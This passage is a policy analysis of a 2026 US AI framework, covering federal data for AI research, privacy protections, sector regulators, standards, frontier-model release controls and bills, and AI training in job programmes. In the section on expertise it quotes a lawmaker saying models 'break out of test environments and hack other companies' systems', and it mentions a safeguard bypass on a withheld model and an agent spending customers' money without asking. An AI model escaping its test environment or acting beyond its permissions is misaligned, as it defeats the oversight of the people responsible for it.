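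Other agencies have since joined. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) named more than 15 contributing agencies. NASA, for example, is to analyse over 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The $5 billion covers research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, so it is unclear how much will go towards preparing data.

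Some of the awards pay for data directly. In October, the Department of Energy announced $159 million for 12 larger projects, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects of all sizes (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One of the 12, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size so that models can train on it.

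People disagree about how much of the Genesis money is new. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, points to funding that predates the mission and argues that the department appears to be relabelling its existing budget. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The president's order could not itself provide new money.

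The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is smaller and mainly serves universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024, with computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, and that the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators.

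So far, NAIRR looks more useful as a source of computing than of federal data. The ten datasets NSF chose to add to the pilot all came from universities and non-profit institutes. They include a turbulence database from Johns Hopkins and a collection on shipwrecks from the University of Michigan. These datasets may be excellent for teaching, but they do not provide access to any agency's own records.

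### Does access to data lead to innovation?

There is good evidence that access to data can affect innovation. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced first and kept under restrictive terms until the public Human Genome Project sequenced them too. Those genes were later the subject of roughly 20 to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, so even a short delay in open access seems to have reduced innovation long afterward.

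Abhishek Nagaraj found a similar effect for satellite images in *The Private Impact of Public Data* (2022). NASA's Landsat satellites captured usable images of some regions later than others, partly because of clouds and technical faults, so Nagaraj could compare regions imaged early with regions imaged late. The images nearly doubled the rate of major gold discoveries, and small exploration firms gained ground on large ones.

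However, both studies measured the effects of giving people data they had lacked. Much of the Framework's proposal would tidy up data that anyone can already download, which would probably bring a smaller benefit.

Weather forecasting is only one case, but it suggests that careful data preparation can matter as much as access. Google DeepMind's 2023 model GraphCast beat the leading conventional European forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. They trained it on a European archive that merges decades of scattered observations into one consistent global grid. Without that archive, they would have had to reconcile the records of thousands of stations and satellites themselves. In biology, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology says in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* that the United States has failed to provide high-quality data in a usable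 way.

### Who gains when computing power is unequal?

Equal access to data does not give everyone an equal chance to use it. A gold prospector could study a Landsat image with modest equipment, but training a large AI model takes computing power that few universities can afford. The AI Action Plan acknowledges this and proposes a financial market where start-ups and academics could buy computing time without signing long contracts. The Wilson Center found that the government had not created this market.

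Clean data could still narrow the gap a little. A large company can pay engineers to repair a messy dataset, while a small laboratory may give up, so the laboratory gains more if an agency repairs the data once for everybody. Some useful models are also small enough for a well-funded university to train, though doing so is expensive. GraphCast, for example, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's AI chips. For the largest general-purpose models, though, computing power would remain the obstacle, and free data would mostly help companies that already have enough computing power.

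Genesis tries to supply both. By July 2026, its partners had promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to AI models, according to the Department of Energy (2026). GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to the shared platform. But the order requires strict vetting of users, so access is much more restricted than a public download. In *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, BISI, a small think tank, expects the early gains to widen inequality between large and small research bodies.

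If Congress wants the data request to help newcomers, it should probably fund computing time alongside it, which the request does not mention.

### What agencies cannot simply release

Some of the most valuable federal data is about people who gave it in confidence. When an agency collects information for statistical purposes under a confidentiality pledge, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 forbids using it for anything else without consent. An employee who deliberately leaks it can go to prison. Statistical purposes include describing a group, but probably not training a commercial chatbot. Breaking the pledge would also make people less willing to answer surveys, and response rates for labour statistics are already falling.

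Removing names from a dataset is not enough to protect privacy, because a dataset that identifies nobody by itself may do so in combination with others, which OMB calls the "mosaic effect." The Census Bureau tested this on its own 2010 tables. It reconstructed individual records from the published totals, matched them with commercial databases and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Some demographers object that guesswork would have produced many of the same matches. Even so, OMB requires agencies to consider all other publicly available data before they release anything sensitive, and this requirement gets harder to meet as AI makes matching easier.

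One protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. The agency picks a number, ε, and guarantees that including or excluding any one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of √2/ε. If ε is 0.5, that is about 2.8 people, which hardly matters in a county of 50,000 but is 28% of the population of a city block with ten residents.

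The error grows as the agency publishes more. If it divides the same ε equally among 100 counts that cover the same people, the typical error in each grows to about 283. Better methods reduce the error, but privacy and detail still conflict, because AI developers want many detailed variables and publishing them uses up the privacy allowance. The Bureau used a more elaborate version of this method for the 2020 census and kept the state totals exact.

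The alternative is to keep the data in a secure computing environment and let approved researchers bring their models to it. The AI Action Plan proposes such environments at NSF and the Energy Department, and the Data Foundation, which campaigns for better government data, sees them as an opportunity for responsible sharing. This approach works well when a researcher leaves with a table of averages that staff can check. A trained model is harder to check because it can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later.

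Genesis will have to deal with this soon. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to combine its health records with genetic data from the Million Veteran Program and use Energy Department supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. This could save lives, but veterans cannot change their genomes if the data leaks. Congress should therefore specify in any funding law who may train models on such records and whether those models may leave the secure environment.

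Better formatting also can't help if an agency stops collecting data or takes it offline. In early 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed health datasets and web pages to comply with an executive order on gender, and a federal judge made it restore some of them. That May, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters, although the records from 1980 to 2024 stayed online. Researchers could still train a model on those records, but they would have no new entries to test its predictions against.

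## Can existing agencies and industry standards govern AI without a new regulator?

The White House says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It wants Congress to rely instead on industry-led standards and on existing regulators with "subject matter expertise" in their sectors. Bank regulators, for example, would oversee AI in banks and transport regulators would oversee AI in vehicles, with no agency regulating AI across all sectors.

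The request covers applications, meaning products for a particular use, but not the general-purpose models they are built on. The most capable of these models are called frontier models. The Framework addresses them briefly in Section II, which asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and to plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. An agency could use that capacity to discover that a model is dangerous, but it would gain no new power to stop the model's release.

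### Medical AI and the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the best example of a sector regulator coping with AI. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, under a device law that dates from 1976.

The FDA generally regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the agency asks for more evidence as the risk to patients rises. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software's result is either a referral to a specialist or a recommendation to retest in a year. In a trial of 900 patients at ordinary clinics, it caught about 87% of those whose disease had gone beyond the mild stage and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. FDA reviewers have long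 experience of weighing missed cases against false alarms, which a new AI agency would have to build from nothing.

AI products also change after approval, and under the old law a significant update could require a new review. Congress solved this AI-specific problem in 2022 by amending the FDA's statute to let makers submit a plan of expected changes in advance. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it.

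This method works only for a product with a definite purpose. Anyone can show a general-purpose chatbot a photograph of a retina and ask what is wrong. If the developer does not offer the chatbot for diagnosis, the developer may never have to show the FDA how often it misses disease, even if far more patients rely on it than on IDx-DR.

### Chatbots and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over general-purpose models because its main legal power covers most of the economy. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

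In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not mean that either company broke the law, but they let the FTC compare each company's public promises with its internal records. If a company advertised that its AI agent always asks before spending a customer's money, and its logs showed that the agent often did not, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case without an AI statute. Such cases often end in a settlement that lasts twenty years, requires outside audits and sets rules for that company alone.

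However, the FTC mostly acts after harm has occurred. It has no general power to make developers test a model before release, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It also has less to enforce when a company promises its customers little. The agency's priorities shift with the administration. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, and cited the AI Action Plan as a reason.

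### How a voluntary standard gains force

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits the bodies that write American standards and represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its response, *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), came out on the same day as the Framework. It quotes the request with evident approval but gives no argument for it.

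An ISO standard starts when a member proposes a topic and enough national members agree to work on it. Experts, many of them company employees, write a draft. The members comment, the committee revises the text, and the members vote. A standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it. The process often takes about three years. Consumer groups can take part, but most can't afford to send engineers to every meeting as a large company can.

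The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting failures. An auditor can certify that a company follows it. But the standard sets no minimum accuracy or safety for the AI itself, so a certified company could still sell an inaccurate or unsafe product.

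No law requires a company to adopt such a standard, but its customers may. If a hospital group buys only from certified suppliers, certification becomes a condition of selling to it, and a supplier that lets its certification lapse has broken its contract. Government procurement works the same way on a larger scale. A 1995 law also requires federal agencies to use voluntary standards where practical instead of writing their own.

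Insurers can have a similar effect. In 1894 American insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Insurers could offer cheaper cover to AI companies that meet a good standard, but they can also refuse to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

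Courts also give standards force. In a negligence case, a judge or jury can treat a company's failure to follow a recognised standard as evidence of carelessness. Following the standard helps the company but does not guarantee a win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Legislatures can strengthen the incentive to follow standards. For example, the Texas AI law mentioned earlier protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework.

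All of this requires somebody with leverage over the developer, such as a big customer or a victim who can sue. The market for hospital software largely meets that condition. But a water company attacked by a criminal using a model has little leverage, because it has no contract with the developer and may never learn which model the criminal used.

### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI is the closest thing the government has to an expert body on frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, and a draft bill would make it permanent, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and helps develop voluntary guidance. If it finds that a model can do something dangerous, it can warn the developer and other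 agencies, but it cannot order them to act.

More legal power would not solve the problem without more staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), comments by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology on a blueprint for regulating frontier models, points out that a requirement to pass an assessment before release would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with their releases. The institute also questions the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The White House's wording would allow Congress to pay for government testers.

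Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames the shortage on the current administration's earlier dismissal of AI's risks. In remarks that PYMNTS reported in June 2026, he said there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work".

### Expertise, speed and capture

The White House's appeal to expertise is convincing for applications. A general AI regulator that wanted to judge IDx-DR would have to hire eye specialists or defer to the FDA. The appeal is much less convincing for dangers that don't belong to any sector. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". No sector regulator has much experience predicting when a model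 will do that. CAISI comes closest to having that experience, but it cannot make rules.

Supporters also worry about duplication, since the maker of an eye test might have to satisfy two agencies about the same product. Congress can avoid most of this by limiting the new regulator to the largest models. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's heaviest duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A company that makes retinal software would be far below either threshold.

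Existing agencies can use their powers today, while a new one would first need a statute, staff and rules. But sector regulators can also take years to adapt their rules, and an ISO standard often takes three years, during which the leading developers release several generations of models.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, warns that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. That risk is real, but it comes from the limits, whichever agency imposes them. Stratfor was writing about limits that the Trump administration had imposed without a new regulator.

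Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator overseeing about five companies would be vulnerable because many people with the right skills have worked for one of those companies or would like to. Dividing oversight among many agencies makes it harder for AI developers to capture them all. But company employees help write industry-led standards from the start, so avoiding capture is an odd reason to rely on those standards.

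The free-market James Madison Institute worries more about what the government might do to the companies. It argues that if a developer cannot earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, an administration can demand concessions, at first perhaps for safety and later to restrict speech. This is a good argument against giving one office an unlimited veto, but it is weaker against a regulator with published criteria and an appeal to the courts, since both would limit what the regulator could demand.

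Dividing responsibility also makes it hard to hold anyone to account. In *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*, Saubestre (2026), of the think tank New America, compares a landlord who rejects one applicant after a background check with AI that screens thousands of applicants using records of past discrimination. Housing law already forbids discrimination, but someone has to notice the pattern, and each applicant sees only her own rejection. Saubestre objects that the Framework leaves such harms to existing regulators while declining to build the capacity to deal with them.

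Her point about capacity applies even to the FDA. In February 2025 the administration dismissed some of the FDA's medical device reviewers, including people who worked on AI, and asked many of them to return within days. Agencies need such specialists to contribute subject matter expertise. Congress could fix part of the problem within the White House's wording by funding specialists at the agencies or paying CAISI to lend them some.

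### How the administration came to control releases

The request faced its first serious test within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. By 5 May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the change in the debate "remarkable".

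On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government confidential access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and supports the cut because 90 days is longer than the entire product cycle of some models. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily share information about software flaws.

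The president said the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law and policy site Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing statute, written for a different purpose, to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes the result as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too, presumably because a company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot. The models became available again on 1 July.

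The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, objects that the department had run no formal tests and had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. Outsiders could not tell whether the government was acting for safety or to hurt Anthropic, because the two were already in a dispute.

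OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

None of this violated the wording of the March request, which was addressed to Congress and opposed only a new rulemaking body. Commerce is an existing department using an existing law. But the episode shows a risk of relying on existing powers when none of them fits the problem. Commerce could restrict who received a model, but it had no public test for deciding when it should. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

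On 29 September AI companies signed further voluntary commitments with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have a common standard to check against.

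### Is this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes how much remains unknown, including which models it covers. Conner details the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, though no single step created a licensing system. He also argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary in name only.

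The administration answers with the disclaimer in its order, which is correct in a strict legal sense. A licence is a permission without which an activity is illegal, and as far as anyone outside the government knows, no rule made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in June without approval. The evidence for a system is also thin, since it comes mainly from two companies in one month. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even if Commerce had never taken action involving Anthropic.

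Still, Conner is right about what matters most to a developer, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for almost three weeks will treat a request from the same government almost as an order. An informal system also lacks the protections that usually come with a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and refuses the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, but he objects that the public would have no way to find out.

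He accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a new AI regulator, though the White House had asked Congress not to create one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so all three also conflict with the Framework on preemption.

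| Bill | Who would examine models | Power over release | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A full licensing system |
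| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Binding safety standards, liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That would address Conner's complaint that the system has no basis in law. It would also create the veto that the James Madison Institute fears, so the criteria and the right of appeal would matter a great deal.

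The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which has since been revised, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it, has not formally joined the revised bill. The July version is still worth studying because it had the most detailed answer to what happened to Anthropic. It would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, a serious crime by the model or a loss of control.

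A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would have been up to $10 million a day.

The July bill also made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls on Anthropic for that reason, though it might have found another. The bill combined regulation with industry standards. Companies and experts could still have led the drafting of the standards, but large developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework that drew on widely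 accepted industry practice, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Its weak point was the regulator it proposed. The official summary introduces the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a list of definitions, but none of its nine sections provides for the office's staff or budget. The title of another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, makes the same criticism. Without money for experts, the Under Secretary would have had the legal power that CAISI lacks but the same trouble keeping up with new models.

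The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it, even internally, and developers would be liable when their models' unintentional actions harmed third parties. Liability would help victims who have no contract with the developer, whom voluntary standards mostly leave out. CAISI could also require companies to set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These powers would make CAISI a regulator, which the White House is unlikely to accept just because the office already exists.

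It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Maloy, the Republican, says the bill gives companies clear rules and "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work", while letting states such as her own Utah set their own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues say its main drawback is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, including orders to stop a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government would still depend largely on voluntary testing to detect emergencies.

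## How would AI training reach schools, job programmes, apprenticeships and land-grant universities?

The White House wants Congress to "ensure" that existing programmes include AI training, but only by "non-regulatory methods". This can therefore work only if schools and training providers want to teach AI or want federal money tied to teaching it.

The available tools vary widely in strength. Agencies can issue guidance explaining that providers may spend existing funds on AI, send experts to help them, or run prize competitions, but providers can ignore all three without penalty.

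A grant priority is stronger. When the Education Department runs a grant competition, it can make a topic an absolute priority and consider only applications on that topic, or make it a competitive preference and give those applications extra points. Suppose two school districts compete for a teacher-training grant and score 88 and 86 out of 100. If the second district earns five extra points for including AI, it wins. The first district still doesn't have to include AI, but it will probably mention it the next time it applies.

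The strongest tool is a condition on money that providers already depend on. For example, a law could withhold job-training funds from any local programme that doesn't offer AI classes. Congress can attach such conditions as long as they aren't coercive, but they may not count as "non-regulatory".

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on school funding, forbids federal officials from using grants to mandate or control a school's curriculum. Congress tightened this ban after the Obama administration's $4.35 billion Race to the Top competition, which gave states extra points for adopting common academic standards. Most states then adopted the Common Core standards, which many parents and politicians saw as a federal curriculum. Giving extra points for AI is similar, but milder as long as officials leave the content to schools. Congress could change the ban, but it would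 be odd for a Republican Congress to weaken local control of schools for the sake of AI classes.

Washington also has limited financial leverage, since it usually supplies only about a tenth of the money for public schools.

### Schools and the Presidential AI Challenge

The administration had begun using these tools in schools almost a year before the Framework. The White House's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Executive Order 14277, 23 April 2025) created a task force on AI education under the director of OSTP. Its members included the secretaries of education, labor, energy and agriculture.

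The task force was to form partnerships with AI companies, universities and non-profits, which would write online lessons in AI literacy and critical thinking for schools. The education secretary had 90 days to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI, and 120 days to start favouring AI in certain teacher-training grants. In July 2025 the Education Department published a letter on the use of grants and proposed making AI a priority when awarding them.

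For example, a school district might include AI in its application for a teacher-training grant to win the extra points, then use the grant to send a science teacher on a course. She could then teach her class how to check a chatbot's answers. Every step is voluntary, and a small district with nobody to write grant applications may never apply.

The free lessons avoid that problem because any teacher can download them. They also cost the government little, since companies have pledged to provide materials. But a company has a commercial reason to teach children its own product, and a lesson on using one chatbot well may include little about when to avoid chatbots. Schools would benefit from an independent review of these materials, which the order does not require.

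The order also created the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition in which pupils use AI to address problems in their communities. A team might design a tool that predicts which local roads will flood, for example. Teachers can enter too. GovExec reported that officials at a September 2025 task force meeting promised toolkits, webinars and classroom guides for the competition. The competition can give keen pupils a worthwhile project, but it mostly reaches children who already have an interested teacher.

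The order assumes that using AI in class improves education, which is a separate question from whether children should learn how AI works.

### Job programmes

The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration distributes most WIOA money to states by formula. State and local workforce boards and American Job Centers then run the programmes, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The centres help people find work or training.

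Suppose a bookkeeper named Dana loses her job and visits her local American Job Center, where an adviser helps her decide what she needs. She might attend a free computer workshop, or the centre could pay for a course from the state's list of approved providers. Dana will learn about AI only if her local board has included it in the workshop or a suitable course is on the list.

In August 2025, the Department of Labor explained in *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* how workforce boards could use WIOA money to pay for AI training. Basic AI skills can count as part of the digital literacy help that WIOA already funds. If a good AI course is not on the state's approved list, the board may be able to contract with a college directly. Governors can also keep up to 15% of their state's WIOA allotments for statewide activities, including trials of AI training.

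WIOA requires local youth programmes to include 14 kinds of service. The department says AI teaching can count as career information, preparation for college or training for an occupation, depending on its content. Local areas must spend at least 20% of their youth money on work experience, and the department encourages them to seek placements that involve AI.

All of this was already legal, but the guidance makes it easier for a cautious local official to approve an AI course. It provides no new money and sets no target for how many people should take one. The Arizona Department of Economic Security's *Guidance for State and Local Workforce Development Systems on TEGL 03-25* passed the advice to local boards and service providers, and New Jersey summarised it in its own guidance. The advice therefore reached at least some states, but it is much harder to find out how many people like Dana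 have learned anything as a result.

The simplest way for Congress to ensure that young people in these programmes can get AI training would be to add it to WIOA as a fifteenth required service. This would impose a mandate on local boards, though of a familiar kind, and the White House would have to decide whether to object.

### What the AI Literacy Framework contains

On 13 February 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) issued its AI Literacy Framework, voluntary guidance for state agencies, colleges, job centres and other providers on what to teach. The framework defines AI literacy as basic competencies that let people "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly". It concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and divides AI literacy into five areas. The last column of the table applies each area to Dana.

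| Content area | What it covers | What Dana might do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI principles | How AI learns patterns from data, and why it can be confidently wrong | Ask a chatbot the same tax question twice and compare the answers |
| Explore AI uses | Drafting, summarising, data entry, forecasts and other work tasks | Go through her old month-end routine and mark the steps AI could help with |
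| Direct AI effectively | Giving context, examples and clear instructions, then refining the result | Request a payment reminder, then add the customer's history and see what improves |
| Evaluate AI outputs | Checking facts, gaps and logic | Find the invoice that an AI summary left out |
| Use AI responsibly | Confidential data, workplace rules and accountability for results | Remove bank details before uploading a ledger |

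The department also gives seven principles for teaching this material. Learners should practise on real tasks, preferably from their own industry, and develop human skills such as judgement and communication alongside AI skills. Providers should first check whether people have the devices, internet access and basic computer skills they need. Providers should also train the managers, teachers and career advisers who will help learners, show people where they can study further, and update courses often as the technology changes.

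The AI Literacy Framework's advice is mostly sensible, and a provider starting from nothing could build a decent course on it. But the framework sets no minimum hours and no test, so providers could claim to follow it with either a one-hour webinar or a two-month course. Employers will therefore learn little from a certificate of AI literacy. The department lets employers and providers decide how much skill is required, which makes sense because the framework covers both nurses and warehouse staff. It could still publish a sample test for the basics.

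All five areas also treat the worker as someone who uses AI, but many workers will first encounter AI when an employer uses it on them. Software may screen Dana's job application before she has used an AI tool at work. She would benefit from knowing what such software does and what rights she has, but the five areas cover very little of either.

Keith Sonderling, then the deputy labor secretary, said the department's AI Workforce Hub would include the AI Literacy Framework and information on the law about AI in hiring. In GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*, he also said that much of workers' reluctance to use AI comes from a lack of basic AI literacy, and that he hoped training would "get rid of some of the fear". Training may help people who are afraid of the unfamiliar, but a bookkeeper who understands AI very well could still worry that it will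 do her job. Whether such training raises earnings is a separate question.

### Apprenticeships

Registered apprentices have a job from the start, so AI training would have to reach them through their employer's programme. A sponsor, which may be a company, a union or a trade association, writes standards that set out what apprentices will learn at work, their classroom instruction and their pay rises. The Labor Department or a state agency then registers the programme. The sponsor adds AI training by changing the standards. An electricians' programme might include a unit on checking fault diagnoses that AI suggests.

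To reduce paperwork, Executive Order 14277 directs the Labor Department to support apprenticeship standards that an industry writes and registers once for the whole country, so that employers can adopt them without registering their own. The department also plans to fund a centre to advise on AI in apprenticeships, according to *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* (2026), a brief from the education and employment non-profit JFF.

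In July 2026 the federal government began offering Workforce Pell grants, which extend college aid for low-income students to short job-training courses. The grants can cover an apprentice's classroom instruction if an eligible college offers it and it meets the programme's other requirements, according to the Department of Labor's *Opportunities and Flexibilities for Registered Apprenticeship Sponsors to Utilize Workforce Pell* (2026). A course must last at least 150 hours to qualify, so a short AI literacy class could be funded only as part of a longer one.

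The administration's main target covers all apprentices, whether or not they study AI. A second executive order of April 2025, on skilled trades, called for one million "new active apprentices". This phrase mixes up two counts. New apprentices are those who start during a given period, while active apprentices are everyone in training at a given moment.

The latest figures also conflict. In August 2026 Sonderling, by then acting labor secretary, said there were 530,000 active registered apprentices, which put the administration about halfway to its goal (Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*). But Work Shift, a news site about job training, reported 714,000 active apprentices that month, up from 679,000 when the president set the target. If Sonderling's figure were correct, the number of apprentices would have fallen by more than a fifth since then.

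He probably meant people who had started since the president took office. The Labor Department had registered 345,000 new apprentices by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Losing Ground on Key Trump Jobs Initiative* (2026). Even then, reaching 530,000 by August would require a faster pace than the usual 300,000 or so a year, and Work Shift reported that new starts were falling. The 714,000 figure fits the department's other data much better.

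Whether the administration reaches a million apprentices depends largely on whether it counts new or active ones. At 300,000 starts a year, a million new apprentices would start within a presidential term without any extra effort. Reaching a million active apprentices is much harder, and Marek Laco, a Labor Department official, told Work Shift that this is the goal. On current trends, JFF projects only about 850,000 by 2030.

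About 118,000 active apprentices, roughly one in six, are active-duty service members in a military scheme, according to the Department of Labor, so a new civilian programme would not reach them. Only 46.5% of apprentices complete their programmes, so a large share of those who start would miss any AI training that came near the end.

The administration is now paying employers for results. Arkansas received $35.8 million to run a manufacturing programme that offers employers $3,500 for each new apprentice. Bloomberg Government estimates that if the programme's other grants paid the same amount, they would produce about 51,000 apprentices in all. But paying employers to hire apprentices does not ensure that the apprentices learn about AI. Congress could encourage this by paying a little extra for each apprentice who passes an AI unit.

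John Pallasch, who ran the Employment and Training Administration in Trump's first term, warns that apprenticeship is "not a quick fix" for labour shortages or displacement. Deborah Kobes of the Urban Institute, a think tank, says employers who cut back on entry-level hiring usually take on fewer apprentices too. If AI reduced entry-level hiring, apprenticeships would therefore become scarcer just when young workers needed them most.

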